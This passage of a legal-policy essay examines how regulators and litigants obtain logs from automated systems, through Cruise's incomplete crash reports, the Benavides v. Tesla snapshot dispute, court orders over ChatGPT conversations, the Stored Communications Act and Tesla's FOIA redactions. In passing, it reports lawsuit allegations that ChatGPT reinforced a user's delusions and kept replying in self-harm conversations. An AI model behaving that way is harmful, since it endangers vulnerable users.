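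The suspension also gave the DMV a way to obtain more than the video. To get its permit back, Cruise had to provide an analysis of the crash's causes, explain why it had not shared complete data at first, and hand over everything it gave NHTSA for the federal investigation. Cruise could not operate without a driver in California until it had satisfied the DMV, whereas a company facing a fine can pay it and disclose little more.

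The threat of losing a permit gives a regulator only limited leverage. It did not make Cruise disclose the dragging, which the DMV learned about from another government agency. The DMV already had the full video when it imposed the suspension. Withdrawing a permit is also drastic, and a regulator may hesitate to do it to a service that many people depend on. The most important limit is that most companies that sell AI software do not need a permit, so a regulator that wanted their logs would have to rely on other penalties.

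### Whether reports are enough

The Cruise case is strong evidence that regulators need access to logs even when companies must report incidents promptly and face prosecution for lying. The company knew about the dragging but left it out of two reports in a row, even though the form required it and the law provided penalties. NHTSA found out because it had the recording.

The omission was also unusually easy to catch, because the crash happened in a city and was soon in the news. While settling with NHTSA, Cruise reviewed its older reports and added necessary details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without serious injuries. An agency has much less reason to ask for recordings of such crashes, so gaps in the company's account could easily go unnoticed.

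Defenders of reporting can reply that a report is meant to show an agency where to look and when to demand more. By that standard, the order worked reasonably well. At 7:25 on the morning after the crash, Cruise emailed NHTSA to say it would file a one-day report and to offer a briefing. The agency replied with questions and asked for the video, which it had about 16 hours after the crash. Even the defective report disclosed that a driverless car had hit a pedestrian, which alone would have justified asking for the data.

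A written report also puts the company's account of events on record. Nobody could establish which video the DMV had seen in its meeting, but it was clear what Cruise had left out of its reports to NHTSA. The federal civil penalty and the criminal charge were both based on those reports.

Either benefit helps an agency get the log only if the agency has the power to demand it and does so before the log disappears. Cruise had its car back within hours and the data were copied overnight, so they were unlikely to be lost. If an AI service deletes its logs after 30 days, a 15-day reporting deadline like the AI Act's could use up half the time an agency has to demand them. A reporting rule would be more useful to investigators if it also required the company to preserve the log as soon as it learned of the incident.

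## Benavides v. Tesla: getting a car's log through a lawsuit

At 9:14 p.m. on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

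McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and nobody has disputed that. It was much less clear what Autopilot had detected and whether it should have warned him or braked. NHTSA didn't issue its crash reporting order until two years later. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo got the log by suing Tesla, but not until October 2024.

### The collision snapshot

When one of its cars crashes, Tesla normally receives a file it calls a snapshot. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes the process. The car's Autopilot computer bundles and compresses the crash data and sends the bundle to Tesla, whose system unpacks it and distributes the contents across its servers. Tesla can then make an augmented video showing what the car's systems were detecting and commanding before the crash.

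McGee's car sent its snapshot within about three minutes. Tesla's servers acknowledged it automatically, and the car marked its own copy for deletion. This is standard practice for Teslas, according to Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post report, *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. Tesla then had the only copy that anyone could easily open.

Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol was the first to ask for the data. He testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he didn't need a subpoena and dictated a letter for him to send instead. The letter did not ask for the snapshot, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which draws on the trial transcripts and is openly hostile to Tesla. Riso received call logs and other data from the car's entertainment system, and a copy of the owner's manual.

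That June, Riso took the car's two main computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some files for him and said they were corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Whether he had switched it on mattered because doing so can start a software update, which could overwrite the deleted snapshot.

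### Requests, hearings and an inspection

The family sued in April 2021, and Angulo sued in August 2022. In discovery, each side can send the other a request for production, a written list of the documents and data it wants. If the response looks incomplete, the requesting side can file a motion to compel, asking the judge to order the other side to produce the rest.

The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and the augmented video in May 2023. Tesla found footage from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. It said it had searched its index for the identifiers of the car's computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. In March 2024 the magistrate judge handling the discovery dispute told Tesla to produce any augmented video that existed. The two sides couldn't agree on how to put his instruction in writing,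 so they returned to him in May, when Tesla said it had no more log data.

The magistrate judge could do little more. A judge can order a company to hand over a file, but if the company says it has no such file, somebody else has to show that it does.

The proof was in the car's two computers. The Highway Patrol had kept them for five years, and the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. By then the plaintiffs had brought in a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from damaged Teslas. He strongly opposed the idea, telling Thadani and Siddiqui that he would advise exactly that if he wanted to destroy evidence. After a long negotiation, the two sides agreed on terms for him to work from a forensic copy, which includes deleted data that has not yet been overwritten.

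They inspected the computers together at the end of October. In a Starbucks near the Miami airport, greentheonly opened the copy on his laptop. Within minutes he found the missing data, still marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot on the night of the crash.

Alan Moore, the forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, also found the snapshot's file name, its location on Tesla's servers and its checksum, a code for checking whether two files are identical. These details let the plaintiffs specify the file they wanted. According to Electrek, they subpoenaed the server logs, and Tesla produced the original file when it faced a sanctions hearing. The file had been on Tesla's servers since 9:16 p.m. Florida time on the night of the crash.

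### What the log showed

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides agreed on. While McGee was reaching for his phone, the car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, the parked Tahoe and a pedestrian. It sounded no alert and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot aborted 1.65 seconds before impact and displayed a visual alert, but no reason for the abort was recorded.

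Greentheonly made an augmented video from the data, and the plaintiffs played it for the jury. It shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, distances the car would have covered in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds at 62 mph. The plaintiffs also argued that the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet, or nearly four seconds away. Moore testified that the car's map marked the area as restricted for Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, yet Autopilot had stayed on.

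Some of the data helped Tesla. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the 45 mph limit that Autopilot's cruise control applied on that road. About a minute before the crash, the car had displayed a warning that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the company would never have thought of hiding the snapshot, because it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

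Tesla's records of McGee's earlier driving supported both sides. In the three months he had owned the car, it had given him 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot. Tesla saw this as more evidence that he was a reckless driver. The plaintiffs could reply that Tesla had recorded the misuse and done little to stop it.

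### The penalty for not producing the log

The plaintiffs asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, for a default judgment, which would have decided the case in their favour without a trial. Failing that, they asked her to treat Autopilot as proven defective. They argued that someone at Tesla had tried to delete the snapshot from the servers. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that somebody had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. Tesla replied that it had searched diligently and made an honest mistake. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, later told the Post that the company had been "clumsy".

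In April 2025 Bloom refused both requests. She found too little evidence that Tesla had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy them, and called its failure to find them negligent. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' legal and expert costs for obtaining and testing the data, as Tesla had already offered to do.

Bloom also reasoned that the plaintiffs had suffered little harm beyond delay and expense, because they had all the data three months before the trial. This makes sense if the aim is to decide cases on their merits, but it gives companies a poor incentive. The penalty is smaller when plaintiffs find a missing log, because they have lost less, and plaintiffs who never find it will usually struggle to prove that it existed.

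Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic evidence that nobody can restore or replace. It applies if a party should have kept the evidence for expected litigation but didn't take reasonable steps to do so. Tesla had good reason to expect a lawsuit after a fatal crash with Autopilot on, so it had a duty to preserve the evidence. But the plaintiffs' experts had recovered the snapshot, so Bloom decided the motion under the parts of Rule 37 that cover disobeying discovery orders.

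The heaviest penalties under Rule 37(e) depend on the company's state of mind, as default judgment does in Bloom's court. AllRide, a self-driving startup, failed to switch off automatic deletion on its email server and lost months of email. After an investigation into the extent of the destruction, the judge entered default against it (Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020)). In Meta v. BrandTotal, which Sidley summarises, a company had negligently overlooked a log, and the court would not let the jury presume that the log was unfavourable. A victim's lawyer can make it harder for a company to plead negligence by immediately asking it in writing to keep its logs.

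### The verdict and the appeal

The trial began in July 2025 and lasted three weeks. In August, after less than a day of deliberation, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs separately, and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $70 million for Angulo and, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents. Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million.

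The snapshot gave the jury its detailed evidence of what the car had detected. Tesla's failure to produce it also became a large part of the trial. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that three witnesses had testified only about this failure. According to the motion, after the jury had heard this evidence, Bloom ruled that it had no bearing on punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that Tesla's conduct showed "consciousness of guilt" about Autopilot's defects.

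The jury gave no reasons, so nobody can say how much this affected the award. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, told the press she thought the jury awarded punitive damages in response to a cover-up. She was not in the jury room, and Tesla had an obvious interest in quoting her. If she is right, the missing log hurt Tesla far more with the jury than with the judge, and for a reason the judge had ruled out.

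Bloom rejected Tesla's motion in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal (2026)). The case then went to the federal appeals court, where it was still pending in July. That month the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation.

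### What discovery can and cannot reach

The police had the Autopilot computer for five years and never extracted the snapshot. The plaintiffs extracted it within three months of obtaining the computer, mainly because they cared more about the answer and could pay specialists to look for it. They didn't have to persuade an agency that their crash was worth investigating. They could also question Tesla's employees under oath, which discredited the technician's account and produced the testimony about deletion.

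But it took five and a half years to get the data, whereas the NTSB finished its Tempe investigation in 20 months. Tesla did not cause all of the delay, since the plaintiffs first asked for the data two years after the family sued. Even a court order may not speed things up much. In September and November 2023, a state judge in another Florida lawsuit over a death ordered Tesla to produce test records. Tesla handed over 123,000 pages of test records and related material in July 2025 (CleanTechnica, 2025). The judge found that Tesla had wilfully disregarded his orders. According to Electrek, he called its claim that it could not find the records "not credible".

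Plaintiffs also need a claim that survives until they can get the logs through discovery. Before the trial, Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but she let the plaintiffs argue that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers. If she had dismissed the whole case before August 2024, the plaintiffs would probably never have recovered the snapshot. Cost rules out many other claims, because few people could justify paying lawyers and forensic experts for years over an AI system's mistake that cost them a few thousand dollars.

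Most lawsuits over Tesla crashes never reach a jury, because courts dismiss them or Tesla settles, according to Fortune (2025). Benavides Leon's sister and Angulo said they had turned down a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know what Tesla had done. But their lawyers had offered to settle for $60 million, which Tesla refused (Fortune, 2025). If either side had accepted the other's terms, the log might never have become public.

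Such settlements also make it harder for the next plaintiff to know what to ask for. The Benavides plaintiffs could point to two California cases in which Tesla was producing augmented videos. Tesla still argued that the March 2024 hearing had covered car logs and the augmented video but not the snapshot. Bloom rejected this because the video cannot be made without the snapshot. Someone suing over an unfamiliar AI system may not know the name of any file its developer keeps.

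Most importantly, the plaintiffs had a second copy of the evidence that Tesla did not control. Until they recovered the computers, they had been preparing for trial without the snapshot. When an AI service runs entirely on a company's servers, there may be no second copy, and the injured person then has to rely on the company's search. Cars may soon stop providing one too. Greentheonly told the Post that Tesla had tightened access to its crash data and that he could no longer extract the data from a newly crashed car.

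## ChatGPT conversations as court evidence

Once the user and OpenAI have both deleted a ChatGPT conversation, it usually can't be recovered. An expert could search the Tesla's wrecked computer, but ChatGPT leaves no such device to examine.

The lawsuit that has most tested OpenAI's control over these logs is a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other publishers brought similar suits. The publishers wanted users' conversations to find out how often ChatGPT had reproduced their work. The rulings apply to incidents only by analogy and do not bind the judge in an injury case. But the judges had to decide when a company must stop deleting conversations, how many it must hand over and how much weight to give users' privacy, and an injured person's lawyer could face the same questions.

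### The order to stop deleting

OpenAI's 30-day retention period also covered temporary chats, according to the software developer Willison (2025). The publishers complained that OpenAI had been deleting a significant part of its consumer logs since the day the Times sued. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles discovery in the case, asked OpenAI for a legal reason it could not keep the logs, rather than a reason it would not. OpenAI had still not given her one by 13 May, when she ordered it to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. According to *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025), the order included conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws entitled them to have erased.

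OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and her *Order* of 16 May explains why she refused. Nobody disputed that the logs as a whole were relevant. OpenAI argued that the deleted conversations would add nothing to the tens of billions it still had. That is true only if the deleted conversations resemble the others, and Wang was not convinced that they did. She imagined someone using ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hearing about the lawsuit and asking OpenAI to delete everything. If many users did this, the remaining logs would understate the copying, regardless of how many there were.

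OpenAI also argued that the order was disproportionate to the needs of the case, citing engineering difficulties and users' privacy. Wang left that question open and kept the order in force. This was sensible, because a court can lift a preservation order later but cannot recover what a company has deleted.

In June OpenAI (2025) took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, arguing that no evidence justified an order that threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The inference is plausible but weakly supported. Most people who delete a chat presumably have ordinary reasons, and neither judge had data comparing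 deleted conversations with retained ones.

The two sides then negotiated an end to the order. In October the court approved an agreement that released OpenAI from the general duty as of 26 September, about four and a half months after it began. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue preserving data from selected accounts.

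The order applied only to future deletions. Wang issued it more than 16 months into the case, and it could not recover anything OpenAI had deleted in that time.

### Twenty million conversations

The Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million but later tried to hand over only the conversations in it containing search terms related to the publishers' works, according to the law firm Pearl Cohen. The sample was random and covered December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It excluded traffic from business customers and programmers, which would include many of the transcripts from a company's AI agents.

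Wang's *Order* of 7 November required OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. She considered conversations relevant even if they reproduced no articles, because they could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Those conversations are also needed to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces Times articles in normal use, because a set chosen for mentioning the Times would not be representative.

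The sample had to be large because reproduction is rare. In OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the company reported that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million. A random sample of 100,000 would most likely have contained none. In earlier arguments about sampling, OpenAI had relied on Cochran's formula, which gives the number of records needed to estimate a rate:

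n = z²p(1 − p)/e²

Here p is the expected rate, e is the acceptable margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring a rate of 1.2 per million to within 40% either way requires an n of about 20 million.

Wang wrote that OpenAI had not explained why removing identifying details and the existing protective order were not enough to protect privacy. She also cited a copyright case against Anthropic in which another judge had ordered the company to produce an entire sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had been willing to produce the records and that this set no precedent for OpenAI's users.

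Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports that OpenAI told the court nobody would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a protective order. The comparison has some force, since nearly all of the 20 million conversations belonged to people with no connection to the case. But Google doesn't write its users' emails, whereas half of every ChatGPT conversation is output from the product at issue in the lawsuit. The same would be true in a suit over a death.

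Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026, finding Wang's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" (quoted in MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). Under that lenient standard, another judge could weigh the same interests differently and also be upheld. Stein relied on three safeguards: the reduction from billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details and the protective order. OpenAI had cited a precedent about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy than people whose calls were secretly recorded, because the users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI.

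### What came of the logs

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs predate a filter that OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Older logs would also be needed after an accident if the company had since changed its safeguards, because newer logs would show how the repaired system behaves.

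In July the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversations and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its logs and training data for their articles (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They relied on an OpenAI employee's testimony, which they said contradicted the company's earlier claims (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They also alleged that OpenAI had made the data it handed over unfit for analysis (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*). These are one side's accusations, and the motion was still pending in early September. If the accusations are true, the publishers were in the same position as the Benavides plaintiffs, who had to take Tesla's word for what its search had found.

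So far, the logs seem to have helped OpenAI. The publishers' own experts found rates no higher than OpenAI's, and the longest verbatim passage mentioned in OpenAI's brief is 43 words. But the sample came from conversations that OpenAI had retained, so it cannot resolve Wang's question about what users had already deleted. According to PPC Land, the publishers are not yet seeking judgment against OpenAI over ChatGPT's outputs because they say the court must first rule on their sanctions motion. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court had also not yet ruled on fair use in early November.

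The Times had spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies by July 2026, according to O'Brien and Noveck.

### Conversations before a death

A random sample is almost useless to a family that needs one person's conversations. If OpenAI drew the 20 million conversations from a total of 20 billion, each had a one in a thousand chance of being included.

A user's family may already have the conversations. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. When they sued OpenAI in a California state court that August, they could describe what ChatGPT had told him without first having to obtain the conversations from the company.

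However, a user's account does not contain the whole log. The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The conversations can show that ChatGPT kept replying, but the family would need OpenAI's internal records to find out whether its systems had flagged the messages and, if so, why nothing happened.

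Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, 83, at their home in Old Greenwich, Connecticut, and then killed himself. A bank acting as her executor sued OpenAI in December 2025 (Courthouse News, *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, 2025). The suit alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced Soelberg's delusions and directed them at his mother. Some of his conversations were public because he had posted them on Instagram and YouTube (Dataconomy, 2025), but the suit says that OpenAI declined to give the estate the full history (Fortune, 2025).

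The conversations belonged to Soelberg's account, so his mother's executor could not log in and download them. The only public ones are those Soelberg chose to post while delusional. The rest might show ChatGPT urging him to get help, or they might be worse than the public ones. OpenAI can read them all and quote only those that help its case. The estate has sued and can now request the full history in discovery, but a federal law may give OpenAI grounds to refuse.

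### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when certain service providers may disclose the contents of their customers' messages. A provider may disclose them with the customer's consent, and the government can compel disclosure with a warrant. The Act contains no exception for civil subpoenas, so courts have generally required litigants to request emails from the people who wrote or received them instead of from the email provider.

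Whether the Act treats a chatbot like an email service is unsettled, because the Act covers the contents of "electronic communications" and a ChatGPT user is not communicating with another person. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that this makes no difference. For more than 20 years, courts have treated data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as contents. By the same logic, both the prompts and ChatGPT's replies would be protected. An article in Colorado Lawyer concludes that the Act probably bars civil subpoenas to OpenAI for the contents of chats.

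However, part of the Act protects contents only if a company holds them solely to provide storage or processing for the customer. A litigant could argue that consumers' chats fall outside that protection because OpenAI also uses them to train its models unless consumers opt out. The Act also lets the intended recipient of a message consent to its disclosure, and OpenAI is arguably the recipient of messages to ChatGPT. Stein's remark that users had disclosed their conversations to OpenAI fits this reading, although he was weighing privacy interests, not interpreting the Act.

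The copyright case does not settle the matter. Wang made OpenAI hand over the contents of 20 million conversations, and neither of her two orders mentions the Act. This could mean the Act is no obstacle when the company is a party to the lawsuit, or only that nobody argued that it was.

OpenAI's policy on civil requests is also unclear. It accepts subpoenas issued through certain California courts, notifies users where it can and produces information "only as permitted under applicable laws". In June 2026 a New York state judge, Rhonda Fischer, blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). But she blocked it because the user had been preparing for litigation, and the law protects such work from the other side.

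If the Act applies, it will hurt victims like Adams most. The Raines already had their son's conversations, but Adams's executor might need the consent of whoever represents her son's estate, and that person may not want to help. OpenAI could also cite a dead user's privacy to withhold evidence against itself. Congress wrote the Act to protect people's messages from outsiders, and it is hard to believe that Congress intended this result.

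### What a search warrant can do

The rule for police is much clearer. In 2025, an undercover federal agent from Homeland Security Investigations was trying to identify the administrator of several dark web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. In a chat with the agent, the administrator described using ChatGPT and repeated some prompts and replies. The government then obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to provide information about whoever had entered those prompts, including the person's other conversations, according to an earlier post by Pfefferkorn.

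The agent's application cited the Stored Communications Act. Pfefferkorn reads this as a sign that the government believes the Act covers AI companies, though she admits the agent may just have copied the wording from a template for email warrants. OpenAI's policy is to release the content of conversations to law enforcement only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. The FBI has also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

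A warrant therefore avoids the problem that a civil litigant faces. But the police use warrants to collect evidence for a prosecution, and after the killings in Old Greenwich there was no living killer to prosecute. Even if the police obtain the conversations, the victim's family has no automatic right to see them.

### Privacy and retention

If AI companies had to keep every conversation for years, fewer families would find that the evidence was gone, but everyone else would have less privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and Pfefferkorn calls the resulting records a "treasure trove for law enforcement". She describes how, once Google began complying with warrants for the identities of everyone who had been near a crime scene, these grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so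 that it could no longer comply. AI companies might do the same if they faced heavy demands for chat logs, which would leave accident investigators with less evidence than they have now.

Short retention protects users, but it can deprive other people of evidence. Adams had no say in whether her son's conversations were kept. If he had used temporary chats and posted nothing, her executor might have had no reason to suspect ChatGPT until the 30-day retention period had ended.

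Stein's three safeguards would not work equally well in a case like this. Sampling protects most users and is a good way to measure how often a chatbot fails, for instance by encouraging suicide when users mention it, but it cannot explain a particular death.

Removing identifying details is slow and imperfect. By November 2025, OpenAI had spent two and a half months removing them from the 20 million conversations, and it told the court that it needed until the end of that month. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a column attacking the order, points out that researchers have repeatedly traced supposedly anonymous data back to individuals. Conversations must be especially hard to anonymise, because people describe their own lives in them. In a death case, anonymising the logs would also do little for the user's privacy, because everyone involved already knows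 who the user is, and it might remove evidence. For example, if a man told a chatbot that his mother was poisoning him, an investigator would need the reference to his mother.

Restricted review suits these cases much better. OpenAI gave the publishers' side access under controls meant to prevent them from copying or printing irrelevant conversations. Giving a family's lawyer access to a single account on the same terms would expose the user and the people he wrote about, but not millions of other users.

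None of this helps if the conversations no longer exist. The October 2025 agreement is a better model for incidents than the order it replaced, because it required OpenAI to keep preserving selected accounts while other users regained control over deletion. A company that learns of a death linked to its chatbot could preserve the account involved in the same way, with little effect on anyone else's privacy. But somebody has to identify the account to the company before the deletion date, and there may be nobody who can do so if the user is dead and the victim's family never knew about the chatbot.

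## Logs withheld as trade secrets: Tesla's crash reports and an Austrian credit score

OpenAI mainly cited its users' privacy when it resisted handing over ChatGPT conversations. Companies also withhold logs to protect themselves, by claiming that the logs contain trade secrets. This claim seldom keeps logs from a regulator or a judge, but it can keep them entirely from the public. Tesla has used it to withhold from the public most of what it tells the US government about crashes. An Austrian credit agency had much less success when it made the claim against a woman who wanted to know why a phone company had turned her down.

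### Three fields in Tesla's crash reports

Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three fields of a crash report from the public: the system version, the narrative and the design domain field, which records whether the car was in conditions it was designed for. Tesla asks NHTSA to withhold all three on virtually every report about its driver assistance systems, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, a running investigation last updated in October 2026. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their narratives. Tesla files about 85% of the industry's driver assistance reports, so the public version of NHTSA's database lacks most of its narratives.

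Fortune (2026) wrote that Tesla can report a crash and leave out the narrative, which is true only of the public version. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company that claims confidentiality must also send the report to the agency's chief counsel, and the agency may reject the claim.

The fields that stay public can still show that driver assistance was on during a particular crash. Electrek used the place, time, vehicle and speed to match Tesla's reports to nine fatal crashes that the police and press had described without mentioning driver assistance. In Moraine, Ohio, every news outlet said that "a sedan" had killed a motorcyclist, but Tesla's report identified the car as a Model X with driver assistance on. A reader would still need at least the narrative to learn what the system did.

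### Exemption 4 and the Argus Leader test

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which may refuse only under one of nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and the much broader category of "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information from a company. Ford, for example, told NHTSA in a letter that its information was "clearly" commercial because it related to the company's internal processes.

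The Supreme Court changed the meaning of "confidential" in 2019, in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the government how much each store took in food stamps. Until then, to withhold information it had compelled a company to provide, an agency usually had to show that releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Court dropped that requirement and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

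The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. Several lower courts have since held that it isn't, according to Crowell & Moring's *Multiple Post-Argus Decisions Hold No “Assurance of Confidentiality” Required*. NHTSA evidently wrote its order with this question in mind. The order cites Argus Leader and tells companies that they have no assurance of confidentiality for any field except the three.

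The new test favours companies that keep everything secret, because it depends more on how a company usually treats its information than on the effects of disclosing it. Honda argued in a letter to NHTSA that the lenient standard courts once applied to voluntary submissions now covers all submissions. If Honda is right, a log that an agency compelled a company to submit is as protected from public disclosure as one the company volunteered.

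A 2016 amendment to FOIA still requires some harm. An agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. For Exemption 4, that means genuine harm to the company's business.

### The Washington Post's suit

The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the withheld data in May 2024, and Tesla joined the case to defend the redactions. Tesla argued that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, according to The Drive.

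A federal judge in Washington ruled on 25 March 2026 that NHTSA may withhold Tesla's version data and narratives, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). The judge considered how Tesla treats its own information, so other manufacturers' greater openness didn't help the Post. It also made no difference that Tesla drivers can see some of the same data on their phones or the car's screen, because that doesn't make the collected data public.

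NHTSA had strengthened Tesla's case by routinely granting its requests for confidentiality, and the judge found that Tesla had reasonably relied on this practice. The reasoning is somewhat circular, since every request NHTSA grants without much scrutiny makes the next one harder to refuse.

The rest of the ruling went against NHTSA, which had not shown how the other manufacturers actually treat the information it had withheld for them. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that the agency also had not met its burden of showing that releasing the design domain field would harm Tesla. NHTSA had withheld the exact locations of crashes under Exemption 6, which protects personal privacy. The judge thought the privacy interest was slight but wanted more information before weighing it against the public interest. No appeal or later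 ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the release of the design domain field and the locations remains undecided.

Unlike Exemption 4, Exemption 6 requires the judge to weigh the public's interest in disclosure against personal privacy. The judge could therefore consider the public's interest in knowing where Teslas had crashed, but not its interest in knowing what the cars did beforehand, which matters far more for safety.

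The harm test also fits crash reports badly. One reason for protecting companies' information is that publishing it could discourage others from submitting similar information, but companies have to file crash reports. Publication might lead them to write shorter narratives, which would be a loss, but NHTSA can penalise incomplete ones.

Two months after the ruling, Tesla released the narratives of 17 crashes involving its robotaxis, a driverless taxi service it started in Austin in 2025. The automated system was not at fault in most of them, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. But Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that at least two seem to have happened while a remote operator was driving. The release covered few crashes, and Tesla still withholds its narratives of crashes involving driver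 assistance. Even so, it is hard to believe that crash descriptions are valuable commercial secrets when every other robotaxi operator was already publishing at least some of its own.

### What regulators can do with a secret

A regulator that has received confidential data can use the data and publish its conclusions. In March 2026, NHTSA was investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving software performs in poor visibility, and it asked for data on eight crashes. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers everything Tesla had marked confidential in its response. The same month, NHTSA published findings that drew on Tesla's responses. In additional crashes the agency found in those responses, the software had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA also reported Tesla's view that a later update might have affected three of the nine incidents first identified.

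The public had to take those findings on trust, but it learned something important about the software. In other cases it learns almost nothing. Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reports that when NHTSA asked about the Austin robotaxis in July 2025, Tesla answered in meetings, and no public version of its response was available.

In the March letter, Tesla asked for secrecy partly because its submission would reveal which data points its cars capture and how it investigates incidents. That information might be useful to a competitor, but it would also help an injured person's lawyer decide which files to ask for.

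NHTSA could refuse more of these requests. In a June 2026 letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked the agency why it lets Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They exaggerated, since Electrek could identify crashes from the details that remained, but they were right that the chief counsel can reject a confidentiality claim. Consumer Reports (2026) has also objected to redacting the narratives, because safety researchers use them to work out how crashes happen.

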